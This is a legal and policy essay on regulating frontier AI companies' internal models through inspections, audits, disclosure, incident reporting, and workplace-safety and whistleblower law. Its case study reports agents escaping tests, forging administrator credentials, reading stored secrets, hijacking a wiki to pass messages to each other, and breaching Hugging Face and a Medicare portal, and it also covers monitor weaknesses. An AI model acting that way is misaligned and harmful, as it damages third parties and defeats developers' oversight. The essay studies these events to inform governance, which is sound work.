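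The leading case on workplace inspections is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's*. A federal safety inspector had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. A federal statute allowed such inspections without one, but the Court ruled this part of the statute unconstitutional.

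The judgment is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the agency can get a warrant without showing that the firm has probably broken the law. It can instead show a judge that it chose the firm under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry.

This suits internal AI systems well, because an agency doesn't need to know about a particular model to follow a general plan. So few companies train frontier models that the plan could be to visit each company once a year. The judge would still have to know what the inspectors meant to examine, but the agency could describe it as "records of which AI systems can launch training runs" without naming a system.

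Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, where owners have long had to expect inspections. The Supreme Court has applied it to liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and car junkyards. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the junkyard case, it set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels and stressed that the exception is narrow.

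Frontier AI would probably not qualify for the exception to the warrant requirement today. The first state law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026, so the industry has no tradition of close supervision. A government could reply that the Court in *Patel* relied partly on the fact that hotels pose no clear and significant danger to the public, which is harder to say of a system that can break into other companies' computers. The government would then have to show that getting a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection, which is difficult because a judge can issue one without warning the company. Legislators would do better to write a quick warrant procedure into the law than to rely on the exception.

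Officials can also demand documents without entering a building, although under *Patel* a company must normally have a chance to contest the demand before it is penalised for refusing. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands have the same limit as the EU's requests, because the agency was asking about incidents it had already heard of.

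### What outside auditors can confirm

An outside auditor can see more than an official with a questionnaire, because the company gives the auditor access. So far, auditors have seldom looked at internal use. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside assurance consisted mostly of ordinary security certificates and tests of particular models, and largely did not cover risks from using frontier models before release.

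Audits can examine a model's behaviour, the technical controls around it, or the company's governance. Evidence about behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models and ways of attacking them change quickly. For a research agent that the company updates every week, an audit of the controls may therefore be the most useful. An auditor can check whether the access system records every new permission and whether the monitors raise an alarm when they should, and the findings will probably still hold after the next update.

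Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, the audit will be as vague as the framework. For example, an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise that two engineers would approve every change to the training code, but can hardly check whether it kept a promise to apply "appropriate oversight" to internal agents.

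The federal government has chosen voluntary audits that start earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on commitments with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House did not announce a way to enforce it.

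In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can use the month between these deadlines to find out what systems a company has, but they should not certify anything until they have the standards to measure it against.

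An "audit" can be a two-week review of selected documents or a permanent presence with access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels, which would stop a company from presenting a light review as a thorough one. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The upper levels matter more than usual for internal systems, because an auditor who sees only the systems a company selects cannot tell whether it left one out.

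METR's work at Anthropic shows what deep access can add. The *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

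Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also dates quickly, because it appeared in October but described the situation in July, and a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker with each new model.

Other reviews have examined the company's systems more closely. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models for a joint risk report, which undermines the claim that outside access to such models is too dangerous to allow. But these reviews were voluntary, and a company with something to hide could have declined. An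 open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers, relayed by Uuk, points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A company could truthfully report that it "uses AI to support research, with appropriate human oversight", and nobody would learn anything. It would be much more useful to know that agents wrote 70% of the changes to the training code last quarter and that engineers reviewed a third of these line by line. The figures are invented, but they answer one of the questions that Charnock and colleagues would put to developers. Their list has four categories:

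- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models internally they use.
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to training code an expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards apply, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
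- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, what behaviour it watches for, and how it revises its rules.

Because a full answer could be a burden, they pick out four priorities: the worrying behaviour a company monitors for and how it plans to respond, the gap in capabilities between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training-code changes that experts review. The last is the best because an auditor can check the figure against the company's records. The question about safeguards is the easiest to answer with general statements.

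They recommend a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This schedule would fit the quarterly summaries in the state laws. They favour a separate report on internal use, because reports that accompany a new product would miss a model that never becomes a product. They also mention a proposal to make each report's depth depend on how much has changed, which would let a company mostly reaffirm its last report after a quarter with few changes.

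Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar federal proposal in October 2026. According to DiMolfetta (2026), it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which is the use that makes research agents important, and would give the federal government a closer look at that work (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government now has to rely mostly on voluntary disclosure and on any information that states pass on.

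Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and could count against the company later. This argument holds for outright lies but is weaker for selective reporting, such as choosing the quarter's best test results, which may never look false. A disclosure duty therefore needs at least occasional checks of the raw data.

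### How to protect trade secrets and security

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information private. A figure for computing power could reveal to competitors that a large training run has begun, and might frighten them into speeding up their own internal research. A detailed account of the monitoring system would help a thief, and possibly a misaligned model that came across it in its training data. A company that has to publish every weakness it finds may also stop looking.

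These objections have much less force against a confidential report to a regulator, so the information can be divided according to who needs it:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| That a system exists, its general tasks and its main safeguards | The public |
| The share of training-code changes that people review | The public |
| Full test results and the computing power that internal research uses | The regulator, in confidence |
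| How the monitors work and where they have failed | The regulator and vetted evaluators |
| Model weights and source code | Evaluators, on the company's own computers |

Sharing information with a regulator carries some risk, because an official's copy of a model's weights could be stolen. Evaluators should therefore work on the company's machines where possible, with access that ends when the evaluation does. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "clean room", a closed environment for examining sensitive material, and limits on how long and how fast auditors can use it. The EU's implementing regulation requires outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment.

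A company may also fear embarrassment, and keeping its disclosures from the public can spare it some of that. It should still have to risk the regulator's bad opinion, because disclosure is meant to let the regulator judge the company. A more serious concern is that scrutiny will discourage companies from testing themselves. The law should therefore require both the tests and the report. California's SB 53 does not require both.

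## Reporting accidents that happen before any release

An accident report can alert a regulator to an internal system it did not know about. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, but it is doubtful whether any AI law required it to. California's law covers unreleased models but mostly excludes accidents in which nobody is hurt. The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm, but its reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market.

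### What OpenAI knew and when

An internal-only research model caused most of the damage. In its technical report, OpenAI found that its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another, unnamed service and somebody else's application on the cloud platform Modal. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

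OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop | Security staff |
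| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the store | Security staff; JFrog, which makes the store's software, hears about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | The public |
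| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

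On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's decisions about whom to tell.

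### Which rules applied in July

Three sets of rules already applied, at least on paper, and New York's was still to come:

| | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force |
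| **RAISE Act** (New York) | The same | 72 hours, also counted from the company's knowledge | The state's new AI office | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| **AI Act, Article 55** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it |
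| **Code of Practice, Commitment 9** | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Applied to signatories, including OpenAI |

Illinois uses the same definition as California and New York, but its law also starts in 2027.

Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, the AI Office could discuss an incident with a company but could not fine the company for failing to report it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office still prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

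### California's high threshold for harm

SB 53 does not care whether a company has released the model. Its reporting form even has to ask whether an incident involved internal use. The difficulty lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
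- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that could apply. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each of these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and find all of them uncertain.

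Since July, the technical report has strengthened the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI. Agents forged administrator credentials, and OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. But *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary on OpenAI's conference presentation of 5 August, says that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents apparently acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI could therefore argue that these agents broke the rules without hiding it.

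The condition about tests is probably met, because OpenAI's evaluation measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws in a closed environment and was not designed to make them attack a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to prove. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion that caused limited financial harm too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage to meet it. California could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and that OpenAI's agents did both. This is a respectable argument, but California would still have to connect the intrusion to harm on that scale. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it did not have to report the intrusion.

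The wording also makes companies decide whether an incident shows increased risk before they report it. The report is supposed to help the state decide this, and officials often cannot do so until they have the details.

If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, 15 days after 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack. Under New York's RAISE Act, the deadline would have been 23 July. The shorter deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and the dispute over the definition would have been the same. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have complied without mentioning that its staff had seen similar behaviour in May.

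### Whether the AI Act required a report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition and criticises its terms as vague.

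The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly meet this definition. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face's dataset servers are unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. A regulator could plausibly argue that compromised servers and copied code are serious harm to property. If the private data that agents read included personal information, the regulator could also plausibly argue that the intrusion breached duties protecting fundamental rights.

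The Code of Practice fits much better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The five days start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July. But the Code covers only models that the Act covers, so whether it applies to the research model depends on the same dispute about the market.

Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and Article 55 applies only to models on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also warns that the duty may not cover the model that carried out most of the incident. However, the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, though MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Some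 lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating.

OpenAI's first announcement described the research model as a "pre-release model". In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that the model was an internal-only prototype that the company had never intended to release. Some of the Act's duties begin before launch if a developer plans to sell a model, so the clarification weakened the case for a duty to report. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the clarification for that reason.

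The best argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the research model. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. OpenAI ran it in the tests with reduced safeguards, but that does not obviously make it a different model. The exclusion for testing before release is also hard to apply to a model already on sale.

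GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could argue that these acts were not serious by themselves, and that the research model would have broken in anyway. But the Act covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", and agents based on both models shared credentials and findings. It makes more sense to treat the intrusion as one incident involving a released model. On that view, OpenAI had to report it if the harm was serious enough.

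*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Suppose that OpenAI had tested only the research prototype that week, and the prototype had attacked the same 41 servers. Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same harm, but no released model would have been involved. The AI Office would then have to show that using the prototype internally counted as placing it on the market, which would be difficult because only a few OpenAI staff used it, for research. A duty to report an attack on another company should not depend on which other models the developer happened to be testing.

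### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Herbosch and to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September. The date of the report is less clear. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI must have contacted the Commission on 20 or 21 July, though this may have been an informal message rather than a formal incident report.

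Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a second incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, mostly to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed a filing about this incident. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) paraphrases Regnier as saying only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which would explain the contradiction.

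In a third case, agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The researchers who exposed the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

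Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the wording allows. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that OpenAI reported the wiki incident but doubts that taking over a dormant website met the Act's threshold. To encourage reports in doubtful cases, the Code recognises that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

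### The Medicare breach and the problem of late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

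Every fixed deadline in the table starts when the company learns of the incident, so the three-month gap does not by itself show that OpenAI would have missed one, even though it is far longer than any of them. OpenAI could have met them all if it discovered the breach in September, but would have been months late if it knew in June, assuming that the breach met the definition. An outsider cannot judge whether the company complied without knowing when it learned of the breach, and that information is in the company's own records.

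The Medicare case also shows that a report can go to the wrong place. A report under SB 53 would go to an office in California, and one under Article 55 to Brussels. Neither law's incident-reporting duty requires a developer to notify the victim of an attack by its agent, or the victim's government, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. A simple improvement would be to require developers to warn victims immediately and send the regulator a fuller report later. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, so a fast warning is feasible once a company has linked the attack to its agent.

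### What incident reports cannot show

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and outside researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems cases. Küsters explains that a developer might miss such behaviour even if it stores its agents' written reasoning, because a suspicious sentence that is easy to recognise afterwards is hard to pick out from millions of records as they arrive.

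OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, but its staff misjudged the alert. They knew that agents were using the software store to move around the network, but decided that the test could continue. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company has some reason not to look too closely. The law could instead run it from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, so that even an ignored alert could start it.

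Incident reports are also a poor guide to normal operation. If one developer reports five incidents in a year and another reports none, the second may have safer agents, fewer agents or worse monitoring. A regulator cannot tell which from the reports alone. To find out, it would need regular disclosures and inspections that cover ordinary use.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near-miss reports would let regulators learn more, and sooner. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents. The AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code does, as Hennis points out. Signatories must consider them when they identify risks, and may have to revise their safety framework or update a Model Report because of them. However, Commitment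 9 requires a separate report to the AI Office only for serious incidents.

In the Hugging Face case, a near-miss rule with New York's 72-hour deadline could have required a report by 30 June, three days after the alert and 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A second report, on the compromise that staff found on 5 July, would have been due by 8 July. To stop the intrusion, an official would have had to understand one of these reports and act on it within days. But a second report about the same test in just over a week would have been a good reason to call OpenAI.

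The rule would have to rely on observable facts, because the staff who saw the June alert did not think it was serious. Developers should have to report an agent that reaches the internet without permission, or gains administrator rights that nobody gave it, even if no harm follows and nobody can prove deception. Arnold and Llerena similarly want reports to cover loss of control and model theft before any harm occurs, and would let an agency adjust the categories as it learns. Aviation offers a precedent for including tests, as Küsters notes that its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

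The main objection to requiring these reports is that there would be too many. Anthropic's monitor alone blocked roughly 20,000 agent actions in August 2026, and no agency could usefully read a separate report on each. Developers could send quarterly totals for actions that their safeguards blocked, and individual reports when an agent got past a safeguard. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws should allow anonymous, combined reports so that companies are not punished for finding problems. That would suit the quarterly totals, but an individual report should name the company, because an official may need to ask the company to stop a test that is still running.

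## Using workplace-safety and whistleblower law

Employers must protect their staff from the equipment they work with, regardless of who made it or whether it is sold. Workplace-safety law therefore avoids the dispute over whether an internal AI system has been placed on the market, which makes the EU AI Act hard to apply. But workplace-safety law protects people's health, while the more likely harms from a research agent are stolen data, damaged software and a developer's loss of control over its own models. Whistleblower law is more useful for now, because employees can tell a regulator about systems that outsiders cannot see.

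### The employer as a user of equipment

The EU's framework directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC) requires every employer to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". The employer must assess the risks, prevent or reduce them, and train and consult its staff. Directive 2009/104/EC adds rules on work equipment, meaning any machine, apparatus, tool or installation that people use at work. The equipment must suit the job. If its safety depends on how the employer installs it, a competent person must inspect it before first use. Equipment that can deteriorate dangerously needs further inspections, including after a modification or an accident.

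These duties apply regardless of where the equipment came from. A factory that builds its own robotic cell has a manufacturer's duties under machinery law and an employer's duties under these directives. The manufacturer's main duties come before first use. The employer's duties last for as long as anyone works with the cell, and a continuing duty like this would suit software that changes every week.

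Britain implemented the equipment rules through the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER). According to Conformance, a British consultancy on product compliance, PUWER covers all equipment that people use at work, however old, including items that need no CE marking. For example, Britain's 1994 rules on electrical equipment, since replaced, did not require a CE marking on a device that a firm built for itself. But if employees used it, PUWER required the firm to ensure that the device's design met the essential safety requirements.

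It is less clear that an AI agent counts as work equipment. The servers that run it are apparatus, and a program can be called a tool. But when EU legislators wanted workplace law to cover software, they named it explicitly. Their 1990 directive on display screens requires programs to suit the task and forbids employers to use them to monitor workers without their knowledge. The equipment rules seem mainly to cover physical things. An authority could avoid this argument by relying on the framework directive, whose general duty does not depend on the definition of equipment, but it would still have to show a danger to workers' safety or health.

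### A research agent under the US general duty clause

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains a similar catch-all. Its general duty clause requires an employer to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm to its employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the clause, and has to prove four things. The table applies them to two invented agents:

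| What OSHA must prove | An agent that writes and runs training code | An agent that also controls power in the company's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard in the workplace threatens the employer's own staff | Usually fails | Met, because technicians work beside the equipment |
| The employer or its industry recognises the hazard | Probably met for loss of control | Met, because live electrical equipment is a well-known danger |
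| The hazard is likely to cause death or serious physical harm | Fails | Met, because an electric shock can kill |
| A feasible measure would remove or substantially reduce it | Probably met, for example by restricting permissions | Met, for example by a lock that only the technician can open |

Recognition of the hazard is one of the easier elements to prove here, even though the technology is new. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld an OSHA citation after a killer whale killed a trainer. No OSHA standard covered working with whales, but SeaWorld's own precautions and records of earlier incidents showed that it knew of the danger. Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe how a model might escape human control, so they could hardly deny recognising that risk.

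The case against the ordinary research agent fails because the agent causes no physical harm. If it sabotages an experiment, the engineers lose a week's work, but nobody is injured. OSHA has generally not had to show that an accident is likely, only that one would likely cause death or serious injury. This helps in cases about rare events, but not where the only harm is lost work.

The clause also protects only the employer's own employees. If the agent escaped and shut down hospital equipment, a patient's death would be the kind of harm the Act describes, but the clause would not apply because the patient did not work for the developer. For the same reason, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face's staff no duty under the clause, even if the July 2026 intrusion had put them in physical danger.

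The general duty clause works well for the data-centre agent. If the agent restores power to a rack while a technician is repairing it, the employer cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that software made the decision. OSHA might not need the clause, because it has a specific standard on shutting off power and locking it off during maintenance.

### Harm to people outside the workforce

British law goes further. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to conduct its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to health or safety risks. The duty covers passers-by, patients and neighbours, and it applies whether or not the employer sells anything.

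A developer with a London office might give a research agent broad internet access and weak monitoring. If the agent then left its test environment and interfered with the computers a hospital uses to schedule urgent treatment, there would be good grounds for applying section 3. The Act treats risks from the equipment an employer uses, and from how it runs its business, as risks that arise from people's work, so it should not matter that no employee told the agent to attack the hospital.

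British courts have already applied section 3 to much more than factory machinery. In 2007, a jury convicted the office of London's police commissioner under the section over how the police had planned and run an operation in which officers mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for a suicide bomber and shot him dead. Poor decisions about an AI agent's permissions can expose the public to danger, just as poor decisions in a police control room can.

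The authorities can also act before anyone gets hurt. In a case against the Science Museum in the early 1990s, *legionella* bacteria had grown in the cooling system of a London building. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone outside had inhaled them, because the possibility of danger was enough. Once the prosecution has shown a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. This would help an inspector who could see that an AI agent was dangerous but did not know which safeguard the developer should have used.

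However, the risk must be real, not hypothetical. An inspector might show this for an agent that had already broken out once, but would struggle if the only evidence of danger were a forecast. The harm must also be to health or safety. Copied code and stolen credentials do not qualify, so section 3 would probably not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face even if OpenAI had run the test in London.

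It is also unclear whether section 3 protects people abroad. If a London developer's agent endangered patients in Toronto, a prosecutor could argue that the offence took place in Britain because the company conducted its business there. The company would reply that Parliament wrote the Act to protect people in Britain. No court appears to have decided this for harm caused over a computer network. But the wording of section 3 can cover harm done by software if the software puts somebody's health at risk.

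### Whether safety inspectors should take on AI

The practical case for using workplace law is strong because inspectors already exist and can enter workplaces. In Britain, they can also stop a dangerous activity immediately with a prohibition notice. In the United States, OSHA can inspect without a new statute, though the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that it needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry. Employers' duties under workplace law also apply from an AI agent's first day of work, whether the company calls that work research, a pilot or deployment.

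An inspector who knows how to check the safety guard on a press may not know how to read an AI agent's logs or judge whether a monitor would catch a hidden flaw in training code. Teaching inspectors these skills could solve some of the problem. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also oversees laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms, so a workplace agency can develop expertise in a difficult science. But it oversees them under separate regulations, with notifications and risk classes designed for that work.

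Stretching a statute is legally riskiest in the United States. In the SeaWorld case, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented, arguing that the Department of Labor had no authority to regulate the normal dangers of sports and entertainment. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested regularly. The majority reasoned that Congress had let OSHA regulate dangers at work, not public health in general. An OSHA order meant to protect the whole public from a runaway agent would face the same objection.

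Inspectors should therefore use these laws where an agent controls equipment that can hurt someone, not to supervise AI research in general. Calling a stolen password a health risk would probably fail in court, and might make judges more suspicious of legitimate uses of these laws. Section 3 is more useful as a model for a new AI law, which could give a developer the same duty towards outsiders for the systems it uses, and extend that duty to cover harm to property, computer systems and critical services.

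### What consultation gives staff

European workplace law also gives employees a say when their employer introduces new technology. Under the framework directive, an employer must consult workers or their representatives about how new equipment affects their safety and health. Directive 2002/14/EC requires companies above a certain size to inform and consult staff about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. A decision to deploy a research agent that takes on half of the engineers' tasks would probably qualify.

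Germany goes further through works councils, which employees elect to represent them. Since 2021, an employer has had to tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the company's expense.

A works council can also delay technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, because the employer needs the council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation committee. This rule would often apply to research agents, which normally record which engineer gave them which instruction. But the council would be concerned about surveillance of engineers, so it might ask the company to keep fewer logs or delete them sooner, which would make an agent's misconduct harder to investigate.

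A 2024 case in Hamburg showed the limits of this right. An employer let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own accounts, and the works council tried to stop it. The labour court ruled for the employer, partly because the employer could not see what individual employees did with the program. The court's reasoning did not depend on what ChatGPT could do. A works council would therefore have little basis under the monitoring rule for blocking an internal agent that could escape its test environment but kept no records about individual staff.

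The AI Act adds a duty to inform workers before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, but a research agent is not usually high-risk. Employees might still learn through consultation that an agent exists and what it will do before it starts. That information seldom reaches an AI regulator, because employee representatives have to keep trade secrets confidential. Under the framework directive, workers can complain to an authority that their employer's safety measures are inadequate, but this right covers safety at work rather than danger to the public.

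### Employees as sources of information

Employees who know about an internal system can report it even if it doesn't affect their own working conditions. A single engineer may be able to tell a regulator that a model exists, that it has access to the training code and that the company's monitor failed to detect its most recent escape.

Whistleblower law is meant to stop the employer from punishing that engineer. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that it places very little burden on companies, because they only have to refrain from retaliation. They also argue that insiders' reports remain useful even in a heavily regulated industry, citing the more than $2.2 billion that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US financial markets, has paid to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is imperfect because the commission rewards successful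 tips, while the AI measures below mainly offer protection.

Ordinary whistleblower law often protects only people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain why this is too narrow for AI. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn", partly because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

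Three measures address this problem in different ways:

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act, Article 87, with Directive 2019/1937 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People protected** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
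| **Concerns** | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| **Recipients** | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a covered role with power to act | The employer or an authority; the public in some cases | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power to act |
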